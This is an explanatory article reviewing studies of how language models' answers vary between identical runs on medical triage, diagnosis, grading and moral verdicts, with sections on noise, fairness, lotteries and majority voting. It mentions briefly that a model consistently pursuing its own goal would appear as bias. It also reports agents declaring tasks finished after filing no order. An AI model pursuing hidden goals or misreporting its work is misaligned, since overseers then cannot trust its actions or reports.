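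Newer models look much steadier in a larger test. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 dilemmas in which two opposing recommendations are both medically reasonable, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Each model answered each dilemma ten times at temperature 1.0. Eleven of the models gave the same recommendation in all ten runs on at least half of the dilemmas (a median entropy of zero). Six of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, did so on at least three quarters.

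Twenty-five physicians each answered the same 50 dilemmas once. They were divided on 24 of them, with neither option getting more than 70% of the votes.

The medians don't show that models were less consistent on a minority of cases. For a typical model, at least nine of the ten runs matched on 82% of the dilemmas, and fewer matched on the other nine or so. The study counts a nine-to-one split as near-perfect agreement, but even then one pair of runs in five would conflict. Chandak and colleagues also randomised the order of the two options, so some of the remaining variation may come from the order and not from sampling.

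Models may have become more consistent between the two studies, but the results can't establish this because the studies had no cases in common.

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, has been studied for longer, including in Franc and colleagues' 2023 test of GPT-4. Newer chatbots still give some patients a different urgency level from one run to the next. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, published in 2026, ran 50 short urology cases three times on each of six models. All three runs agreed on 96% of the cases for AQ, the most consistent model, and on 78% for Claude, the least consistent. These results differ by only nine cases, so the ranking is less certain than it looks from the percentages.

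Another 2026 study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, compared two rounds of answers to patients' questions about respiratory problems. Each model gave 150 pairs of answers, and the study classed 94% of the pairs as clinically consistent for ChatGPT-5.5, 89% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% for Grok 4.1. The answers in most of the remaining pairs differed in a clinically meaningful way without contradicting each other. Major changes in triage advice were less common, occurring in two pairs for ChatGPT, five for Gemini and eight (about one in 19) for Grok.

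Models rarely change their judgement when the diagnosis is well defined. *Diagnostic accuracy and repeatability of ChatGPT using textual and radiographic data* tested ChatGPT-5 on reversible pulpitis (inflammation inside a tooth that can still heal), giving it the records of 30 dental patients 30 times each. Agreement between runs was 97% to 98% on the three diagnostic questions with the clearest results.

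### Recent rates on one scale

These studies used different numbers of runs, so their headline figures aren't directly comparable. We describe three more studies below, then convert all the figures to pairwise disagreement.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge who or what was in the wrong in moral scenarios, running each scenario three times. All three verdicts matched in 96.1% of scenarios for GPT-4.1 and 86.6% for DeepSeek.

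*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models three times each on 1,273 medical exam questions. Four models gave the same answer in all three runs to every question they answered. Jev did so for 98.1% of questions and Solar Decide, the least consistent, for 92.3%. The researchers ran the generative models only once, so the results can't show whether decision models are more consistent than generative ones.

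*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied models that grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. In a spot check, GPT-5.6 Luna graded 82 items twice and changed its verdict on 11. OpenAI fixes this model's temperature at 1.0.

| Task | Model | Runs per case | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Jev | 3 | 1% |
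| Medical exam questions | Solar Decide | 3 | 5% |
| Dental diagnosis | ChatGPT-5 | 30 | 2–3% |
| Moral verdicts | GPT-4.1 | 3 | 3% |
| Moral verdicts | DeepSeek | 3 | 9% |
| Urology triage | AQ | 3 | 3% |
| Urology triage | ChatGPT | 3 | 4% |
| Urology triage | Claude | 3 | 15% |
| Respiratory advice | ChatGPT-5.5 | 2 | 6% |
| Respiratory advice | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 11% |
| Respiratory advice | Grok 4.1 | 2 | 15% |
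| Grading against criteria | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 13% |

For the three-run studies, the figure in the table is two thirds of the share of cases whose runs didn't all match. This is slightly too low if any case received three different answers.

The rates are best compared within a task, because the tasks differ in answer format and in what counts as a change. Respiratory answers are free text and count as changed if the difference is clinically meaningful. A urology answer counts as changed only if it moves from one of three triage levels to another. Luna mostly chose a level on a scale, where a change may be a single step. The exam questions are the easiest to answer consistently, because the model picks from four options, one of which is correct.

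### When irrelevant details change the answer

Irrelevant details also change models' answers, but slight rewording may not. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (Subedi, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through their ordinary chat windows in February 2025. It used 52 patient cases, each in four slightly reworded versions, and asked for a diagnosis three times per version. Each model gave equivalent diagnoses all twelve times on every case.

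Subedi then added supposedly irrelevant details to ten of the cases, such as a hobby of collecting teacups or a belief in alternative medicine. The diagnosis changed in three cases for ChatGPT and four for Gemini. Each altered case ran only once, so it isn't clear whether the details reliably led to a new diagnosis or made a previously stable diagnosis vary between runs. The paper's example of an altered case also drops high cholesterol from the patient's history. If the tested cases contained similar edits, some of the changes may have been medically relevant.

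Repeated runs can separate the two effects. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to score the risk that a psychiatric patient would need to go to hospital. They invented 50 patients with 15 clinically relevant features each, then added up to 50 details, such as eye color, recycling habits and a liking for chocolate, in steps of five. They ran every combination of patient, details, model and prompt five times, producing 44,000 answers.

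For each patient, the researchers averaged the five scores with the extra details and compared the result with the average from the original file:

$$\Delta = |\bar{r}_{\text{with details}} - \bar{r}_{\text{original}}|$$

Two averages of five runs will usually differ a little even if the details have no effect, so a positive $\Delta$ alone does not prove that the details matter. A steady increase in $\Delta$ as the list of details gets longer is better evidence, because chance differences should not grow with the length of the list.

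$\Delta$ increased significantly under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B and two for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did not increase significantly under most prompts. The paper's summary describes an effect across all models and prompts, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

A hospital would need a different remedy for each problem. Averaging several runs will help if the risk score varies between runs of the same file. But if the score rises because the file mentions chocolate, the average will be more precise but still wrong, and the hospital would do better to remove the irrelevant details first.

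### Agents that file orders

An AI agent's actions, like its answers, can change between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this with MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system in which an agent looks up patient data and files orders such as referrals and prescriptions. They ran 50 tasks five times each on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7.

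In tasks where the agent filed at least one order, pairwise disagreement between the sets of orders rose with temperature in both models, from 0.08 to 0.29 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.78 for Llama. At the higher temperature, Llama's orders varied in all 43 such tasks.

Many of the differences would matter to a patient. In 26 of Llama's 43 tasks, the agent filed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, the clinical content it recorded differed between runs, most often in the code for the test or procedure, or in a measured value. The medication changed in five tasks and the dose in three.

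The missing orders would be easy to overlook, because the agent declared the task finished in 61 of the 72 runs where Llama filed nothing on those 26 tasks. On three referral tasks, Qwen placed the referral in four runs out of five. In the fifth, it sent a badly formed request, then made the same mistake when it tried again.

Some orders also went to the wrong web address within the records system. To test whether this mattered, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to both addresses on a real server, which accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. The benchmark reports success in both cases, so the agent cannot discover the mistake.

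The benchmark's pass-or-fail verdict didn't reflect much of this variation. For Qwen at the higher temperature, the orders varied in ten tasks, but the verdict stayed the same in all ten. Across both models and temperatures, only two tasks with varying orders passed on every run, and in both, the orders differed only in their text label.

Both models are small and compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, and they passed only 18% to 31% of runs. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways, and the researchers say a leading model might show none of this inconsistency. Many of the errors came from making agents write web requests by hand, which a newer version of the benchmark no longer does. The benchmark also never carries out the orders, so the results describe what an agent tried to do, not what would have reached a patient.

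A side experiment supports the previous section's server-load explanation. When the researchers sent requests one at a time at temperature 0, all 20 outputs for each prompt were identical. With other traffic on the same machine, four of the twelve temperature-0 tests produced more than one version of the text.

### Where flips concentrate

A few unstable cases usually account for most of the flips. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, by having them repeatedly judge which of two answers was better. Across 29 tasks, the average flip rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 14% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Each model had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks. GPT-4o mini never changed its verdict on eight others, and GPT-4.1 mini never did on ten. The paper describes the average as about one evaluation in seven changing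 on a rerun, which is right for the set as a whole but fits few individual tasks.

GPT-5 shows a similar pattern when it assesses research papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked it eight questions about each of two papers and repeated each question 30 times. Overall, 92.3% of the responses were stable. GPT-5 gave the same response in every run for 11 of the 16 questions. All 37 unstable responses came from the other five questions, where they made up about a quarter of the responses. On several of these five, GPT-5 alternated between the answer most experts gave and the answer of the one expert who disagreed.

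Decision models report a probability, so researchers can see how close each case was to a tie. Rao and Callison-Burch ran Jev five times on 819 judgements of whether a student's chemistry answer met a grading criterion. About 3% of the judgements changed at least once. In all of these, the average probability that the answer met the criterion was between 0.4 and 0.6.

Jev returns "met" if the probability is above one half, and that probability shifts only slightly between runs. In Freyer and colleagues' test, the probability of Jev's chosen answer moved by an average of about 0.015. A shift of that size can take a case from 0.49 to 0.51, but it can't reverse a judgement at 0.9. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports similarly small shifts for five decision models that were each given the same 50 comparisons twice. Four of the models made the same decision both times on every comparison, and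 the fifth did so on 96%.

Small shifts can still matter if an organisation uses the probability itself. Suppose a clinic accepts any answer with a probability of at least 0.90 and sends the rest to a doctor. Freyer and colleagues point out that an answer could score 0.91 on one run and 0.89 on the next, so whether a doctor reviews the patient's case could depend on the run, even though the answer stays the same.

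Ordinary language models can change their answers even outside the narrow band from 0.4 to 0.6, because they sample their answers at random. If a model splits 60/40 between two answers on a case, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. With a 90/10 split, they still disagree 18% of the time. Disagreements become gradually less frequent as the split becomes more uneven, without a sudden cutoff.

The evidence suggests that it is difficult to predict which cases are unstable without running them many times. In the legal study, instability in one model weakly predicted instability in another. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, about twice as many as chance alone would produce. Longer questions were slightly less stable for Gemini, but length made no detectable difference for GPT-4o or Claude.

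Human disagreement doesn't reliably predict how much a model's answers will vary either, at least among hard cases. Chandak and colleagues compared physicians' disagreement on each dilemma with the variation in each model's answers. The average correlation was −0.005, and the highest for any single model was 0.29. A model could give the same answer every time to a question that split the physicians evenly.

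Difficulty may still matter. Chandak and colleagues chose dilemmas, and a sample that also included routine cases would probably show a stronger correlation. The near-perfect agreement on Subedi's textbook diagnoses also suggests that difficulty plays a role. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* goes further and describes the scenarios with varying verdicts as open to several plausible judgements, but it identifies those scenarios by the variation in the models' verdicts. To show that ambiguity causes the flips, someone would have to rate the ambiguity independently.

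### How people compare

Several studies compare a model's consistency with that of human experts, but they usually measure different things for each. Wulcan, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction*, had GPT-4o, three vets and two veterinary students look for six symptoms in the records of 250 cats. The researchers ran the model five times at each of three temperatures and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

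GPT-4o was more consistent with itself than people were with one another. The average kappa between two runs of the model was 0.98 at temperature 0 and 0.93 at temperature 1, compared with 0.80 between two people. But two runs of one model are more like one vet reading the same record twice, which nobody in the study did. The result is still useful to a clinic that gives each record to whichever reader is free, because switching to GPT-4o would make its records more uniform.

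*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from 2025 with 137 doctors surveyed in 2017. The doctors had rated how likely they would be to discuss services such as diet advice with two invented patients. Each model took the same survey 137 times, playing a doctor of a different age, sex and type of practice each time. On the five-point scale, the median standard deviation of the ratings was 0.40 to 0.55 for the models and 0.77 to 1.39 for the doctors, depending on the patient and the length of the visit. Both groups varied more when the visit was short.

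The invented doctor changed every time, so the spread in results includes the effects of both changing the doctor and sampling. The models would probably have varied less on an identical case, which makes the spread a rough upper limit on run-to-run variance.

*Assessing diagnostic performance of multimodal AI and human experts* had ChatGPT, Grok and an AI agent called Manus assess dental X-rays in two rounds. The kappa between rounds was 0.94 for ChatGPT, 0.87 for Grok and 0.79 for Manus. The radiologists assessed the images only once, so there is no human figure to compare with these. Measuring human repeatability properly requires asking the same person to judge the same case twice, ideally after long enough to forget the first answer.

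## Why it matters that identical cases get different answers

If an unlucky run rates the chest-pain patient non-urgent and the patient has a heart attack at home, run-to-run variance has caused an error. A second patient might get a defensible rating and still object that it is unfair because another run gave the same file a more favorable one. This objection would apply even if neither rating was a mistake, so a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

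### How noise adds to error

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat a judgement as a measurement in which the human mind is the instrument. Its error has two components: bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the variability of the errors. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), an introduction to the book for radiation oncologists, gives the equation that connects them:

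$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose a model scores a patient's risk from 0 to 100, and the right score is 65. Five runs return 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. Their average is 70, so the bias is 5 points and its square is 25. The scores lie 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10 points from their own average, and the mean of those squared distances is 50. The mean squared error is therefore 75, and two thirds of it is noise.

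Averaging many runs would remove the noise and leave only the squared error of 25 due to bias. Fixing the seed would only make one of the five scores permanent. The squared error would be 225 if that score was 80 and zero if it was 65. The average squared error across all the seeds someone might have chosen would still be 75.

The equation also works for a yes-or-no decision if a right answer counts as an error of 0 and a wrong one as 1. If the chest-pain patient is urgent, 30% of runs are wrong. Bias contributes 0.09 of that 0.30, and noise contributes 0.21, which is half the pairwise disagreement of 0.42. If the patient could safely wait, 70% of runs are wrong, with 0.49 from bias and 0.21 from noise. Because noise is the same in both cases, the hospital can't use it to tell whether 30% or 70% of runs are wrong.

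Daniel Kahneman had studied bias all his life before he turned to noise, the variation in judgments of the same case. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he recalls finding a lot of it among insurance underwriters judging exactly the same thing, and says he was most struck by how little people knew about it.

The book divides noise into types. Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, such as when one oncologist always draws larger tumor outlines than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases. Wahid and colleagues describe occasion noise as a part of pattern noise that comes from passing factors such as fatigue or time pressure. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

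Run-to-run variance is the language model's equivalent of occasion noise, because the same judge gives different answers to the same case. The causes differ, though. A hospital can give a tired radiologist a rest, but a model's answers vary even under ideal conditions because sampling is part of how it produces text. Occasion noise is also much easier to measure in a model, which can be run on the same file 100 times in an afternoon with no memory of earlier runs.

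### Rare answers and large numbers

Mean squared error can make a rare, dangerous answer look unimportant. Suppose that in one run in 1,000, the model scores a patient 60 points too low and the hospital sends them home, which could kill them. This adds 3.6 to the mean squared error, about as much as if every score were off by 1.9 points, an error a doctor would hardly notice.

If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 runs, it will give 1,000 dangerous answers on average over a million decisions. A tester who ran a case ten times before launch would have had a 99% chance of seeing none. A patient whose file goes through the model every day for a year has a 31% chance of at least one dangerous answer, assuming the runs are independent. Anyone who can resubmit a case can also keep doing so until they get the rare answer they want.

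A thousand nurses who each saw 1,000 patients and made the same mistake at the same rate as the model would also be expected to make it 1,000 times, so the large number doesn't make the model worse than people. But each nurse would make the mistake about once and might put it down to bad luck, while the company that runs the model can see the whole pattern.

### Which errors vary between runs

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from variance and how much from bias. They gave each question to the same model at least 30 times, then divided the variance by the total error to get a measure they call error-incoherence. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same errors on every run, to 1, where its errors have no consistent direction. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, and the models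 included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family.

The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning across all the tasks and leading models tested. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also split each question's runs into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both, but variance made up substantially more of the error in the longer half.

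An unusually long run on a given question is a warning sign, but it is not a reason for a hospital to make its model reason less. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, generally helps. In the experiments, it improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the answer options than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions, and we would learn little about the models from it. The experiments can't rule this out. A hospital could still use the correlation to decide which answers to check, but it doesn't show that long reasoning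 causes the variation.

The results for model size are weaker. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, the share of error due to variance fell as the models got larger. On the hardest ones, it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. Bias fell faster than variance on those questions as model size increased.

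The share of a model's error that comes from variance can rise even when the model improves greatly. Suppose one model has an error of 100, with 60 from bias and 40 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 25, with 10 from bias and 15 from variance. The variance share has risen from 40% to 60%, but the variance has fallen by more than half. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to calling this share "incoherence" because a model that was almost never wrong could still score close to 1. The post also argues that in most of the experiments the share did not rise with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions. The research team replied, accepting that the word had confused readers and that some of the claims about future AI went too far.

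A low variance share isn't reassuring either. In reply to the criticism, Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, pointed out that a model consistently pursuing its own goal would show up as bias. Repeated runs of such a model would agree.

The figures for the science and general-knowledge tests also include variation from the prompt, because every run opened with a different random set of worked examples. The study's evidence on averaging is clearer. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. In the risk-score example, averaging ten runs would cut the error from 75 to 30, and 25 of the remaining 30 would be bias. An agent usually can't average its actions once it has filed an order or sent a payment.

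### The argument from like cases

The complaint about fairness can be set out in four steps:

1. People whose cases are alike should get the same decision, unless there is a reason to treat them differently.
2. Two runs of the same file are like cases.
3. No reason explains why the two runs ended differently.
4. So whoever gets the worse decision gets it arbitrarily.

A patient rated non-urgent can compare their rating with the one they would have received if the software had drawn a different random number. The argument therefore doesn't strictly require a second patient with an identical file, which real patients rarely have. It also doesn't require either rating to be wrong.

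*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness and machine learning, argues that decisions with serious consequences should be consistent. Someone who is denied a job or loan that a similar person received has good reason to ask why. The chapter adds that inconsistent decisions make it hard to plan, because applicants cannot work towards a known standard when the outcome depends on chance.

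### The judge who tossed a coin

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare language models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who, in their account, settled a hard custody case by tossing a coin and lost his job. Custody was not at stake in the toss, however. According to Keenan's opinion in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull* (2007), two parents could not agree on who would have the children for the preferred part of a holiday, and Shull tossed a coin twice to decide.

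Shull at first argued that he wanted to encourage the parents to settle things themselves, and that neither of them had objected. He later conceded that the toss was wrong. Virginia's Supreme Court removed him from office, but the coin toss was only one of its reasons. In another case, he had made a woman with a history of mental illness lower her pants in the courtroom so that he could inspect a wound, which the court called "even more egregious". The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a coin toss alone would be enough to remove a judge.

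The court held that judicial decisions must rest on the evidence and the law, and that tossing a coin suggests they do not. That impression can make it harder for the parties to accept the result and can damage public confidence in the courts. These objections apply even if the toss gave the holiday to the right parent.

Comparing a language model to a coin toss is only partly fair, because the model's odds depend on the evidence in the file, while a coin's are the same in every case. If a model favors one party in 95% of runs, the evidence largely determines the result. If it splits 55/45, the result for that case is close to a coin toss. The model is worse in one respect, because the losing party never sees the random draw, whereas Shull tossed his coin in open court.

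### Testing the argument

The first step of the argument looks weaker when a case has several defensible answers. Two good doctors may disagree about whether to transfuse a patient with borderline hemoglobin, and few people would say that either doctor's patient was wronged. The error equation doesn't apply here, because there is no single right answer to measure error against. But a doctor who is cautious about transfusions will often be cautious with the next patient too, whereas a model that splits 50/50 may recommend a transfusion for one patient and not for another whose file is identical.

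If both options are reasonable, the choice may well depend on what the patient prefers. A single run hides that there was a choice. Forcing the model to give the same answer every time would make it treat patients more equally, but would still hide the choice. It would be better to tell the patient about both options.

The third step holds even though each run's output includes reasons for its decision. One output may emphasize the chest pain and the next the normal heart tracing. These are reasons for each rating, but they don't explain why one patient's file got the first line of reasoning and another's got the second. A random number or a rounding difference on a busy server caused that, which isn't a reason a patient could be expected to accept.

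Someone could accept all of this and still deny that an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that US law often requires a government to have a rational basis for its decisions, partly because people can't take their case to another government. Private companies have no such general duty. A lender that turns away good borrowers at random loses their business and should, in theory, do worse than its competitors. On this view, applicants have a complaint if the lender discriminates by race or breaks a promise about its criteria, but not merely because its method is poor.

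The chapter replies that choosing between applicants by a coin toss is disrespectful when so much is at stake for them, even if they could try elsewhere. This is persuasive for hospitals, courts and public benefits, where people usually have no alternative. It is less clear that a shop owes a reasoned decision to everyone who applies for a weekend job. The complaint seems stronger when more is at stake and the person can't easily go to someone else.

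Human decision-makers vary too, as people often point out, but this shows at most that a model may be no more unfair than the people it replaces. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* also questions the comparison with individuals, who rarely make decisions about credit, hiring or university admission entirely on their own. They work within organisations that have rules, records and appeals, which exist partly because individuals are inconsistent. A model that replaces the whole process should therefore be compared with the whole process. If the model varies less than that process did, as GPT-4o probably would for a clinic that divides its records among several vets, switching to it reduces the unfairness but doesn't end it.

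### Arbitrary decisions that never change

A system can make arbitrary decisions and still repeat them perfectly. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied simpler prediction models that always return the same answer to the same input. They asked whether a slightly different training sample from the same data would change those answers. In one test, they trained 101 models on random resamples of COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and compared the predictions for each person.

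For about half of the people, the chance that two models picked at random would agree was below 0.7, meaning that the models were split more evenly than 82/18. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so their predictions were effectively coin tosses. A court would use only one of these models, so an auditor who reran a defendant's file on it would get the same prediction every time, even though the developer might easily have ended up with a model that predicted the opposite.

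This compares separate models rather than repeated runs of one model, but it shows a weakness in the most obvious remedy for run-to-run variance, which is to make the model deterministic. Determinism ensures that identical files get identical decisions, which satisfies the first step of the like-cases argument, but it doesn't supply a reason for the decision. If a fixed seed is all that separates "urgent" from "non-urgent", the result is as arbitrary as before, even though it is the same on every run.

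Cooper and colleagues propose that the system should refuse to decide when too few of the models agree. They set the minimum agreement at 0.75, roughly an 85/15 split. When the models predicted people's incomes from census data, the refused cases had an error rate of nearly 40%, compared with 8% for the rest. But on COMPAS, the same rule would have left almost half of the people without a prediction. Someone else then has to decide those cases, and may be inconsistent too.

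Consistency can also concentrate mistakes on the same people. Suppose ten employers screen applicants with the same model, and one applicant gets through in 45% of runs. If every employer uses the model's most common answer, all ten reject this applicant but accept a nearly identical one who gets through in 55% of runs. If each employer instead uses a single independent run, the first applicant has a 0.25% chance of being rejected by all ten and can expect four or five acceptances. Random variation spreads rejections more evenly among borderline applicants, but it doesn't help someone whom the model rejects on every run.

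It is realistic to assume a shared model. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, cite a report that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, use the same vendor for automated hiring. They call it "systemic exclusion" when the same people are turned down everywhere.

### When a lottery is fair

Jain and colleagues argue that some decisions ought to involve chance. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason why fairness requires that someone get something. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them ignores the other's claim. A lottery at least gives the loser a real chance of getting it, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

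Broome extends this to unequal claims. If equal claims deserve equal chances, it would be odd for a slightly weaker claim to deserve no chance. He therefore favors a weighted lottery, in which every valid claim gets some chance and stronger claims get better odds. Some public schools and medical schools have admitted students by lottery, and hospitals have used lotteries to allocate Covid-19 treatments.

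Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objects that a weighted lottery can itself be very unfair. In Jain and colleagues' version, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 99% chance of surviving with it while the other has a 1% chance. A lottery weighted by those figures would give the kidney to the second patient one time in 100. They accept the objection and propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed outright, the weakest fail, and chance decides only among those near the cutoff.

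One test of a partial lottery used Swiss unemployment records, with places in a support programme for a quarter of the people. The places were meant for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, but only 63% of the people selected strictly by predicted risk were in that group. The partial lottery gave half of the places to those with the highest predicted risk and drew the rest from the people on either side of the cutoff. This lowered the benefit by just 0.8%, because the predictions could barely distinguish between people near the cutoff. In a separate simulation with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered the expected benefit by about 2% and reduced systemic exclusion by more than 20%.

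A language model's variation is not a fair weighted lottery, even though stronger cases tend to succeed in more runs. The odds in a fair lottery must reflect the strength of people's claims, but a model's odds also depend on its settings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the chest-pain patient's chance of an urgent rating from 70% to 85%, although nothing about the patient had changed. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery on similar grounds. Nothing ensures that its results match people's claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. An organisation that wants a lottery should choose the odds itself and tell the applicants.

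A lottery also makes sense only when people are competing for something scarce. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice for this reason, because a court must judge each defendant separately and one person's guilt has no bearing on another's. The same is true of most diagnoses and insurance claims. If two patients with chest pain need the only free bed, a lottery between them may be fair. But whether either is having a heart attack is a question of fact, and diagnosing one correctly doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for the other.

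## Voting over repeated answers

A hospital can't average decisions such as "urgent" and "non-urgent" the way it can average risk scores. The usual substitute is self-consistency voting, which means running a case several times and returning the most common decision. Voting almost always makes decisions more repeatable, but it improves accuracy only on cases where the model's most common answer is right, and users generally can't tell which cases those are.

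### How the method works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They expected that different lines of correct reasoning would meet at the same answer, while mistakes would end in many different places. The method samples several complete runs at a temperature above zero, discards the reasoning, and counts the final answers. If $a_i$ is the answer from run $i$ and there are $K$ runs, the result is

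$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if run $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$. The arg max is the answer with the most votes.

Wang and colleagues compared a vote over 40 runs with a single greedy answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Gains on commonsense questions were smaller, such as from 75.3% to 81.6% on one set. They also weighted each vote by the probability of the run's text. On GSM8K, this gave 74.1% accuracy, almost the same as a plain count, when they adjusted the weights for text length, but only 59.9% when they did not. The models they tested are now several generations old and made frequent, scattered arithmetic mistakes that current models rarely make.

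With more runs, the vote shares get closer to the model's answer distribution, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on maths problems. They also found that the best temperature was often close to 1.0 with many runs, because more varied reasoning improved the final vote. It was lower with few runs, because a small sample can easily miss the most probable answer when the answers are widely spread.

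### When a vote improves the odds

Suppose that a case has two possible decisions, and that each run is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number of runs, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_K = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{j} p^j (1-p)^{K-j}$$

If the chest-pain patient really is urgent, $p$ is 0.70. In a vote over five runs, exactly three are right 31% of the time, four 36% and all five 17%, so the vote is right 84% of the time.

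| Right in a single run | 3-run vote | 5-run vote | 15-run vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 65% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |

When the model is right in fewer than 50% of runs, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer. If it rates a patient's file correctly in 40% of runs, a vote over fifteen runs has only a 21% chance of being correct. Near 50%, voting changes little unless the number of runs is very large. If the model is right in 55% of runs, even a vote over 101 runs is correct only about 84% of the time.

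Voting improves repeatability in every row. Two single runs of the chest-pain file disagree 42% of the time, compared with 27% for two five-run votes and 10% for two fifteen-run votes. In the 40% case, disagreement falls from 48% to 43% and then 34%, but there it falls because the vote returns the wrong answer more often.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an answer with a 30% share can win if the wrong answers are diverse. Suppose a model names the right diagnosis in 40% of runs. If the other runs all name the same wrong diagnosis, a five-run vote is right 32% of the time. If the other runs are spread evenly over six wrong diagnoses, the vote is right 60% of the time, with ties broken at random.

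Voting may have helped even very weak models on arithmetic because there are so many possible wrong answers that they rarely match. The smallest model in the original study solved 4.1% of the GSM8K problems with one greedy answer and 7.3% with a vote. Many high-stakes decisions have only two or three possible outcomes, so wrong answers are much more likely to match.

### Easy and hard cases together

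The condition for voting to help applies to each case separately, so high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that voting will help. Suppose a model is right in 90% of runs on half of its cases and in 40% of runs on the other half. A single run is right 65% of the time overall. A three-run vote raises this to 66%, but a five-run vote is back to 65%, and a fifteen-run vote is right only 61% of the time. With unlimited runs, accuracy would fall to 50%, because the vote would always be right on the first half and always wrong on the second.

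Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this rise and fall when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions. Extra runs kept improving results on easy questions and worsening them on hard ones, which they define as questions where some wrong answer is more probable than the right one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still says that accuracy improves steadily with more samples, which is true only if there are no such hard questions. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, proves that for decisions with two possible answers, an early gain or loss from voting need not last as runs are added.

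For a two-answer mixture like the one above, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of runs. If a share $\alpha$ of cases are right with probability $p_1$ above one half, and the rest with probability $p_2$ below it, the best number is, up to rounding,

$$K^* = \frac{2\ln\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}$$

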